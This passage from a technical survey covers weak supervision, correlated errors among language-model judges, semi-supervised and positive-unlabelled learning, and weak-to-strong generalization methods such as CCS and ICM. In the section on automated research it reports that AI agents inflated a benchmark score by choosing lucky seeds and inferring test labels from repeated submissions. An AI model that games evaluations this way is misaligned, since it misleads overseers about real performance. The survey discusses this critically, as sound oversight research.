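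The formula cannot determine the signs, because all the agreements would stay the same if every rule gave the opposite answer. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that the rules are better than chance on average. The derivation also holds only if each rule is equally accurate on good and bad programs. In the running example, the tests pass 95% of good short programs but fail only 60% of bad ones, so they don't meet this condition.

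Independence is the more dangerous assumption. Suppose that the second and third rules share a blind spot, such as crashes on empty input. Each is still right as often as before, but they are now wrong together on 12.5% of submissions instead of 5%. Their agreement rises from 0.30 to 0.60, and the estimates change:

| Rule | True correlation | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with a shared blind spot |
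|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The best rule now ranks last in the estimates, which makes the labels less accurate too. Suppose that half of the submissions are bad and that the first rule's errors are still independent of the others'. On 18% of submissions, the second and third rules agree with each other and disagree with the first. With these estimates, the label model gives the pair a 95% chance of being right, but the true chance is 37.5%. The end model would therefore learn from high-confidence labels that are mostly wrong for these submissions.

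With only three rules, the agreements would not reveal the mistake. A fourth rule could reveal it, because different triplets would then give different estimates for the same rule. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) distinguishes label models that assume independence from those that include dependencies between the rules. Snorkel can estimate some of these dependencies from the data.

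A blind spot shared by all the rules, like the one fake positives fall into, is harder to find. If every rule checks only how a program behaves on ordinary input, the rules' errors may be independent given whether the program works on ordinary input. The equations then fit perfectly, but they give each rule's accuracy at detecting that property, and the end model learns the wrong concept.

### Language models as labellers

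Engineers now use language models both to write labelling functions and to label cases directly. *DALL* (2026) presents a system in which people and language models define labelling functions by filling in a structured specification instead of writing code. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* that functions written by language models often depend on surface features such as particular words. Their system adds functions based on word statistics and on meaning, and uses a small labelled set to remove unreliable ones. On eleven text datasets, its functions covered 98.9% of cases on average, compared with 78.6% to 95.1% for earlier automatic methods.

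*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) used weak supervision to find wrong reference answers in a benchmark of database queries, a task close to the running example. Four language models each wrote a query for every question. Forty-four labelling functions compared these queries with the reference answer or checked the reference answer against the wording of the question. Snorkel's label model combined the results, and a further step learned which language model to rely on for each kind of query. On 298 hand-checked questions, the system found 93% of the wrong reference answers, and 91% of its flags were correct.

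The label model contributed less than this suggests. The full system's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.919. The label model alone scored 0.890, the same as a simple majority vote of the four language models. On the 200 questions sampled at random from the benchmark, the label model scored slightly higher than the vote, at 0.803 against 0.784.

Zhou and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the low correlation between functions of different kinds, which averaged 0.081, compared with 0.567 for functions of the same kind. But these are correlations between the functions' answers, not between their errors. If two rules make independent errors and correlate with the truth at 0.6 and 0.5, they should correlate with each other at 0.30, so an average of 0.081 could also mean that many functions carry little information about the truth. The system performed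 worst where all four language models relied on the same faulty data. It found only four of seven such errors, though seven cases are too few for a reliable rate.

If the four language models erred independently and each was right 65% of the time, they would all give the same wrong answer on at most 1.5% of questions. Zhou and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but other evidence suggests that language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

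Models can agree on errors even more often in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

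*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This comparison is weaker evidence because the human figures come from earlier research and because a surprising event makes all good forecasters wrong at the same time.

A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

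n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ = 0.39 for nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate logically. By the formula, they were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using Dawid and Skene's 1979 label model, closed at most 11% of this gap across four datasets, even with access to the true labels. The "true" label here was the majority answer of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed widely, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

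Better models do not seem to solve the problem of correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

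The triplet method would underestimate the error rates of three such judges used as labelling functions. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.56, any two are wrong together on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. With that correlation, their agreement would be 0.87, and the method would estimate each judge's error rate at about 3%.

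Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent but does not always give better labels. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of comparisons, while the three leading models alone reached 93.3%.

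Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that when a label model wrongly assumes the judges are independent, its error rate may never fall below a fixed level, however many judges are added. In their example, each judge is better than chance, but for one class the judges sometimes nearly all agree on the wrong answer, which the model treats as overwhelming evidence. A label model with the correct pattern of dependence can use the strength of the agreement to identify the class, and its error rate falls to zero as the number of judges grows.

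Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small trusted set. In the running example, this works only if the judges share the same errors on long programs as on short ones. It also matters who wrote the programs. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. So if an AI system writes the submissions, similar judges may miss the bugs it tends to produce. A stronger model trained on the judges' labels might not copy every error, which is the hope behind weak-to-strong training, but that depends on what the stronger model has already learned.

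### Pseudo-labels and consistency training

Semi-supervised learning treats the untrusted data as unlabelled. The oldest approach is self-training, in which a classifier learns from the trusted set, labels the other examples, and then learns from those labels, called pseudo-labels. To limit mistakes, engineers usually keep only the pseudo-labels for which the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold.

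Consistency training instead changes an input in ways that should not affect its label, and penalises the classifier if its answer changes. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone shifts it a little or distorts its colours. FixMatch, by Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combines this with pseudo-labels:

1. Alter an unlabelled image slightly, for example by flipping or shifting it, and let the classifier predict its class.
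2. If the highest class probability is at least 0.95, use that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the image for now.
3. Distort the same image heavily and train the classifier to give it the pseudo-label.

The quantity to minimise is ℓ_s + λℓ_u, where ℓ_s is the ordinary loss on the trusted examples and λ sets the weight of the unlabelled ones. For a batch of M unlabelled images,

ℓ_u = (1/M) Σ 1[max p(y | weak(x)) ≥ τ] · H(ŷ, p(y | strong(x))).

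Here τ is the threshold, weak(x) and strong(x) are the two altered images, ŷ is the pseudo-label, and H is the usual penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Few images pass the threshold early in training, and more do as the classifier improves.

FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images and the rest of the training images unlabelled. Pseudo-labelling alone reached about 50% in the same comparison. With four labels per class, FixMatch reached 88.61%, although the results varied considerably with the choice of labelled images.

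These figures depend on knowing which changes leave the label intact. In code, renaming variables consistently is safe, so the classifier should learn to ignore it. Changing "<" to "≤" is a smaller edit but can break a program, so training a bug detector to ignore it would make the detector miss bugs it is supposed to find.

### When unlabelled data can help

*Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) traces most semi-supervised methods to the smoothness assumption that inputs close together probably have the same label. Unlabelled data can help define "close". Under the cluster assumption, two inputs are close if they belong to the same dense group, so the boundary between classes should pass through regions with few examples.

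When this assumption holds, the classifier needs labels only to learn which class each cluster belongs to. If a cluster contains 5% of all cases, the chance that 100 randomly chosen labels miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The gap between the learned classifier and the best available one can therefore shrink exponentially with the number of labels n, roughly as e^(−n), instead of at the usual rate of 1/√n.

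Finding the clusters also takes data. *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (2019) restates a 2008 theorem by Singh and colleagues, which gives conditions under which a learner with m unlabelled examples can do as well as one that knows the clusters in advance. The gap between clusters must exceed a constant times ((log m)²/m)^(1/N), where N is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the smallest usable gap takes roughly 1,000 times as many examples. Representing the data in fewer dimensions therefore helps, provided the clusters stay apart.

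Other results show when unlabelled data cannot help. Seeger considered a model in which one set of parameters determines which inputs occur and a separate, independent set determines their labels. Unlabelled inputs give information only about the first set, so they do not change the estimate of the labelling rule. Schölkopf and colleagues similarly concluded that unlabelled inputs do not help to predict the label if the input causes the label, but can help if the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

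Code seems to be an unfavourable case, because a program's text determines whether it works. By this argument, a collection of 100,000 unlabelled programs shows what people write but not which programs are correct. Unlabelled programs might still help in two ways. First, a programmer's carelessness may affect both style and correctness, which would link the two through a common cause. Second, as Mey and Loog note, a classifier's overall error depends on which inputs are common, so unlabelled data can still show where accuracy matters most.

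Semi-supervised methods can also make a classifier worse. Krijthe and Loog proved that, for a broad class of classifiers, the unlabelled data always has some possible labelling on which the semi-supervised classifier does worse than one trained only on the labelled set. Only an assumption about the data can rule that labelling out. *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* likewise notes that unlabelled data can be useful if we assume a relation between the labels and the distribution of the inputs.

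Most of these results also assume that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. If the trusted set contains only short programs, a cluster that contains only long ones will never receive a label from it, however many short programs people check.

### Confirmation bias on shifted data

A typical failure of pseudo-labelling is confirmation bias, where the classifier learns from its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues reduced this bias by training on blended pairs of images and including a minimum number of labelled examples in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) finds that the bias is worse with fewer labels, and that better pseudo-labels early in training reduce it.

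A shift between the datasets makes confirmation bias more likely. Suppose most bad short programs contain a wrong formula, while most bad long programs mishandle a rare case. A classifier trained on the short programs learns to detect wrong formulas. It may then give a long program with correct formulas and a rare-case bug a 0.97 probability of being "good", above the 0.95 threshold.

Suppose this happens to 10,000 bad long programs. They all enter the training data with the pseudo-label "good", alongside only 200 bad programs with correct labels from the trusted set. After another round of training, similar programs that had a 90% probability of "good" may also pass the threshold. A higher threshold does not solve this, because it removes uncertain predictions, and these are confident and wrong. Adding more short programs to each batch would not help much either, since few of them contain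 the rare-case bugs.

Consistency training can make the error more stable. If the classifier misses the bug in the original program, it learns to miss it in every harmless rewrite too. Testing on held-back trusted examples would not reveal this, because those examples are short.

The experimental evidence is mixed, at least for moderate changes. Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Change*, trained a language model to grade student essays and tested it on other essays under unseen grading criteria. They compared five versions of the model, each with and without pseudo-labels for the test essays under the old criteria. Pseudo-labels raised the F1 scores of four versions by 0.023 to 0.033 but lowered the best version's score from 0.403 to 0.383. All five versions scored higher with human labels for the same essays than with pseudo-labels. The dataset had only 500 essays,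 so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

### When people trust only one class

Sometimes the trusted set contains only bad cases. A company may have a file of confirmed incidents but no outputs confirmed to be harmless. *Self-PU* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. Doctors know that diagnosed patients are ill, but the undiagnosed population contains both healthy people and ill people who have not yet seen a doctor. Treating everyone without a diagnosis as healthy would teach a classifier to underestimate how common the disease is.

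Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for the hidden bad cases. Let π be the share of bad cases in the unlabelled data, and let L(bad) and L(good) be the loss on a case if its true label is "bad" or "good". The average loss that we want to minimise is

R = π E_bad[L(bad)] + (1 − π) E_good[L(good)].

The second term needs confirmed good cases, and we have none. But the unlabelled data are a mixture of bad cases, with share π, and good ones, with share 1 − π, so

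E_U[L(good)] = π E_bad[L(good)] + (1 − π) E_good[L(good)].

Solving for the last term and substituting it into the first equation gives

R = π E_bad[L(bad)] + E_U[L(good)] − π E_bad[L(good)].

Every average now uses either the confirmed bad cases or the unlabelled data. In effect, the formula treats all unlabelled cases as good, then subtracts the penalty this wrongly adds for the bad ones among them.

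Of the 60,000 long submissions that passed their tests, 20% are bad. If a detector flags 90% of the confirmed bad programs and 26% of the unlabelled ones, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the estimated error is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.26 − 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.10. Of the 26 percentage points flagged, 18 are bad programs and 8 are false alarms, and the detector misses another 2 points of bad programs.

The estimate needs a value for π, which Chen and colleagues take as known. If the engineer in this example thought 10% of the submissions were bad instead of 20%, the estimated error would be 18%. During training, a flexible network can also memorise the confirmed cases and push the sum of the formula's last two terms below zero. This sum estimates the loss on good cases, which cannot be negative, so a common variant replaces it with zero whenever this happens.

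The formula also uses the confirmed bad cases to represent all bad cases. This assumes that they are "selected completely at random", meaning that every bad case has the same chance of being confirmed, whatever its features. In Moreno-Torres and colleagues' notation, the selection variable s may depend on Y but not on anything else about the case.

Incident files rarely meet this condition, because people confirm the incidents they notice. Suppose 20% of submissions are bad and the confirmed bad programs are mainly ones that crashed. The detector flags 90% of the confirmed bad programs but only 50% of all bad programs. If it also flags 10% of good programs, it flags 18% of the unlabelled submissions. The estimated error is 0.02 + 0.18 − 0.18 = 2%, while the true error is 18%.

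Training on this estimate makes the detector worse at finding bugs that people missed. If a kind of bad program never appears among the confirmed cases, it contributes to the formula only through E_U[L(good)], as a good program would, so classifying all such programs as good gives the lowest loss.

Chen and colleagues combine the method with pseudo-labels. Their system gradually adds its most confident predictions, both bad and good, to the labelled data, and removes them if its confidence in them later falls. This can undo early mistakes, but kinds of bad programs that the system misses would tend to stay in the data, confidently labelled "good".

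## The view that a pretrained model already holds the answer

A pretrained model may have learned what separates working programs from broken ones before anyone labels an example. If so, labels only need to pick out that concept among those the model already represents, which takes far less information than teaching it from scratch.

Suppose a network's activations contain 1,000 features that could each serve as a yes-or-no answer, and one of them is "this program works", while each of the other 999 matches the correct label half of the time, by chance. The chance that a particular wrong feature matches 20 correct labels is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, so the chance that any of them does is about 0.1%. Faulty labels can also identify the right feature if there are more of them. With 200 labels, 20% of them wrong at random, the right feature matches about 160 and a wrong one about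 100, give or take 7. The labels could even all come from easy programs, provided the same feature marks working programs of every length. But the calculation assumes that the wrong features are unrelated to the right one, and "this program passes its tests" is closely related to it.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a model that can write complicated programs should also represent whether a program does what the user wanted. They also found that for their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks.

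### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They studied an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples. Its test accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels. Its test accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
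3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its test accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's level towards the ceiling:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means it is worse.

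The models came from the GPT-4 family of 2023. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but recovered almost none with the smallest supervisors. On the data behind ChatGPT's reward model, a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

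Training rewards a student for copying its supervisor's mistakes as well as its correct labels, so it is not obvious why the student should ever do better than its supervisor. With unlimited data, it should copy the mistakes perfectly and PGR should be zero. Burns and colleagues suggest that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to learn. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, but they still learned some of them. PGR on the language tasks would have been 15 percentage points higher if the researchers had used correct labels to choose when to stop, instead of training to the end.

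The confidence loss reduces this copying by mixing the student's own answers into the labels. Let f(x) be the student's probability that example x is bad, and f_w(x) the supervisor's. The loss is

L = CE(f(x), (1 − α) f_w(x) + α f̂(x)),

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction, and f̂(x) is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 20% chance of being bad and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 20%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 80%, so the student can keep its answer. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the weak labels time to establish the task.

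With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly reduced performance for smaller students. Using it also requires knowing how common each class is, because the loss adjusts its rounding threshold so that the right share of each batch counts as bad. It is a form of pseudo-labelling, so it can reinforce confident mistakes.

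Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models may be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones, whereas their student models had never learned to imitate small models. The students had probably also seen similar tasks, with human answers, during pretraining. The first reason applies to the running example, because a strong model of code could easily learn to predict which bugs the tests miss.

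### Retraining only the last layer

A model that has learned to copy faulty labels may still represent the right answer internally. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit linear probes to the final activations of a large model. The probes reached 72% accuracy on average. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the probes reached 78%, so this fine-tuning had made the right answer easier to read from the activations. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%.

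This suggests using the untrusted data to train the network and the trusted set to learn how to map its features to labels. Last-layer retraining, which *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced for models that rely on misleading cues, works this way. An engineer trains the whole network on the large dataset, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on a small clean set, which in effect makes it a linear probe.

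The clean set has to be balanced so that the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. In the running example, the cue is whatever in a program's text predicts its test result. The 1,000 trusted programs contain 760 good ones that passed, 40 good ones that failed, 80 bad ones that passed and 120 bad ones that failed. Taking 40 from each group gives 160 programs, in which half of those that passed and half of those that failed are good. A last layer that relied only on the test result would be right half the time on these programs, so the refitted layer has to use something else.

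The method can fail if the network never learned the right feature, which leaves the new layer nothing to use, or if the new layer still uses the cue. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-served group but remains susceptible to misleading cues. Balancing also requires trusted examples of every group, but a trusted set of short programs contains no long fake positives.

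### Contrast-consistent search

If the answer is already in the activations, it may be possible to find it without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, look for a feature that behaves logically, as truth should. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, x⁺ and x⁻. For code, x⁺ could be "Does this program work? Yes" and x⁻ the same text with "No".
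2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that a probe cannot simply detect the final word.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true, by minimising the loss below.
4. Answer each question with the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

For n questions, the loss is

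L = (1/n) Σ { [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))² }.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is zero. Both terms are necessary, because a probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0 from the first term but 0.25 from the second, while one that always answers 0 has a loss of 1 from the first and 0 from the second. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

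Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested the effect of putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the right answers could still be recovered from its activations when its outputs were wrong.

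The loss stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so CCS separates answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment was more accurate, which uses the test labels to choose between the two. A tiny trusted set could serve the same purpose. If the probe is right on 71% of cases, the majority among 25 trusted examples identifies the correct assignment about 99% of the time.

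A trusted set of that size can correct the sign but not the choice of feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes the most prominent difference left after the subtraction in step 2 is the knowledge sought. Many other properties also satisfy the loss. For example, a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and the probabilities of those two outcomes also add up to 1.

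### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a labelled dataset D the score

U(D) = α Σ log P(y_i | x_i, D without example i) − I(D).

P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to label y_i when its prompt contains the other labelled examples. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can recognise. I(D) counts contradictions. For example, two programs cannot both be right if they give different outputs for the same input and the task allows only one output.

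Suppose there are 1,000 programs. If the labels are random, the model can give each label a probability of about 50%, and the sum of log-probabilities is 1,000 × ln(0.5) = −693. If the labels follow a concept that the model represents well, each might get 90%, for a sum of −105. But if every label is "good", each might get 99%, and the sum is higher still, at −10. The count of contradictions is meant to exclude uninformative labellings like this one.

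Trying every set of labels is impossible, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions by changing whichever labels improve the score U most. It keeps the change if U rises. If U changes by Δ ≤ 0, it keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where T shrinks over time. This lets the search recover from early mistakes. The score is also a shortcut, since *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares mutual predictability to pseudo-likelihood, which statisticians use in place of the joint probability of many variables because it takes less computation.

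Models trained on ICM's labels matched models trained on correct labels at judging whether answers about common misconceptions were true and whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They did better than models trained on crowd workers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses. ICM reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task where models far outperform people, while human annotators reached 60%. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

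They also built a task on which the method should fail. The "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because a pretrained model's representation of quality doesn't include a private preference for sun poems. A few correct labels would have revealed the rule. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test datasets could make both label-free methods and training on easy tasks look better than they are.

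### Closing the gap

More recent work combines weak labels with the strong model's own answers. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the strong model to estimate P(IK) (for "I know"), the probability that it can answer a question correctly. The training data for this comes from comparing the model's answers with correct ones on a separate dataset. On the target task, they train the model on its own answer where P(IK) is above 0.8 and on the weak label elsewhere. They also smooth the weak labels slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

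The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered on three question-answering datasets. The student was Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or the stronger Qwen-1.8B.

| Supervisor | Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 | Selective | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 |
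| Qwen-1.8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Confidence loss | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Selective | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

Selective training did best in all six comparisons, but much of the gap remained. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, it reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for the supervisor and a ceiling of 89.9%. The method also relies on trusted labels from a different task, and the estimate of what the model knows has to carry over to the new one. In the running example, engineers could train P(IK) on the short programs, but if its estimates were overconfident on long programs, the method would replace weak labels with wrong answers.

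*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) assesses the reliability of weak labels without using correct ones. It sorts the steps of biological arguments by whether several automatic judges agree on a step and whether they agree on similar steps. Like other methods based on agreement, it cannot detect errors that all the judges share.

The largest reported gain came from automated research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, that worked in parallel to improve PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

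One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses CCS to find a candidate truth direction in the strong model. It gives more weight to training examples on which CCS and the weak label agree, then adjusts the student so that its answer reverses when the two responses are swapped. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, resembles training through a transition matrix. It estimates the weak model's error rates separately for each example, using the strong model's own preferences in place of the trusted labels that Gold Loss Correction uses.

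The score of 0.97 partly reflects the agents' ability to submit predictions as often as they liked and use the test scores to guide their search. Some agents selected random seeds that happened to score well, and some worked out individual test labels by submitting both options and comparing the scores. The best method also transferred to new mathematics and coding datasets, which is better evidence that it works. A second method transferred to mathematics but not to code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the model's preferences well enough.

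Such a search also needs correct labels for the target cases to compute PGR. For long programs that nobody can check, engineers would have to run the search on a substitute task and hope that the winning method transfers.

### The objection from theory

A statistical estimator is consistent if it converges to the right answer as the data grow. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that training on weak labels does not in general have this property. Their result holds under four main conditions:

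- The pretrained model's answers are a mixture of several hidden concepts, such as different personas, and nobody observes which concept produced an answer.
- The desired model uses the same concepts in different proportions. Within each concept, the pretrained model's answers already have the right distribution.
- The weak labels are biased even within the right concept.
- The learner never sees a correct label from the target task.

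An earlier paper, *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of making a strong model talk like a pirate without losing accuracy. A weak model supplies the pirate talk but gets facts wrong, and in one answer it names John Wayne as the star of a Paul Newman film. The strong model has the facts but the wrong style, so the two sources are biased in different ways.

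The proof covers regression with squared error, where training on both sources gives a weight of η to the pretrained model's answers and 1 − η to the weak labels. As the data grow, the student converges to the closest fit to that weighted average. Suppose 70% of one kind of program are bad, but the pretrained model's answers imply 60% and the weak labels imply 40%. Every weighting gives a result between 40% and 60%, and more data make that result more precise without moving it to 70%. If the pretrained model's answers implied 90% instead, η = 0.6 would give 70%, but that weight could not be determined from the data.

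The 2024 paper proposed label refinement as a solution. The strong model receives several weakly labelled examples in its prompt and produces new labels, which in the pirate case have both the style and the right actor. If the weak labels are correct apart from random noise, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. The 2025 analysis allows the weak labels to have a bias that the strong model has no information about. Refinement then generally leaves some weight on the wrong concepts, so it is inconsistent too.

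A defender of this view can point out that the theorem assumes its main claim, that the pretrained model already has the right answers once someone identifies the concept. Somerstep and colleagues also show that a consistent procedure exists under further conditions. It separates the concepts in both sources, matches them, and takes the answers from the pretrained model and only the proportions from the weak labels. They call the procedure idealized because it works only if the data can distinguish the concepts and the weak labels are close enough to the right one to be matched with it. But in a small experiment with personas, a rough version taught GPT-4o-mini the persona without reducing its accuracy, while ordinary weak training reduced it.

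An inconsistent method can also be useful. Weighting figures of 90% and 40% equally gives 65%, which is closer to the truth than either figure. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. According to the paper, the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

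A trusted set could remove the fourth condition. With some correct labels from the target task, an engineer could measure each source's bias and use it to choose the weights. In the running example, this would help with the long programs only if the pretrained model and the tests each had the same bias on long programs as on short ones.

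## The view that trusted data cannot settle what a detector learns

All the methods so far rely on an assumption about the long programs that nobody can test by checking more short programs. Supporters of the fourth view argue that this is unavoidable. If two labelling rules agree on everything the trusted set covers, no algorithm can use that set to tell which rule is correct.

### The proof

Take two rules for code. Rule f calls a program bad if it gives a wrong answer to any valid input. Rule g calls it bad only if it gives a wrong answer to an ordinary input. The rules disagree about programs that fail only on rare inputs. Suppose that no short program is of this kind, but a share q of the target distribution is. (This q has nothing to do with the measure of label quality in the first section.)

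A learner receives correct labels for the short programs, along with unlabelled long programs. Whatever the learner does with them, the following holds:

1. The trusted labels are the same whichever rule is true, because f and g agree on all short programs. The unlabelled programs are the same too, because the rules affect only labels.
2. The learner therefore produces the same classifier h in both cases.
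3. Wherever f and g disagree, h is wrong under exactly one of them. Its two error rates therefore satisfy err_f(h) + err_g(h) ≥ q.
4. Two numbers that add up to at least q cannot both be below q/2. Under one of the rules, h is wrong about at least q/2 of the target cases.

If the learner makes random choices, the same argument applies to its average error.

Suppose that q = 0.4 and that the classifier is right about all other programs. Its error then depends on how many of the disputed programs it flags as bad:

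| Share of disputed programs flagged | Error if f is true | Error if g is true |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 40% |
| Three quarters | 10% | 30% |
| Half | 20% | 20% |
| None | 40% | 0% |

No learner can guarantee an error below 20%. This bound is the same whether the trusted set contains a thousand short programs or a million, because the proof does not use the set's size. The proof assumes only that the trusted set leaves part of the target distribution uncovered, and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps as typical of many high-dimensional problems.

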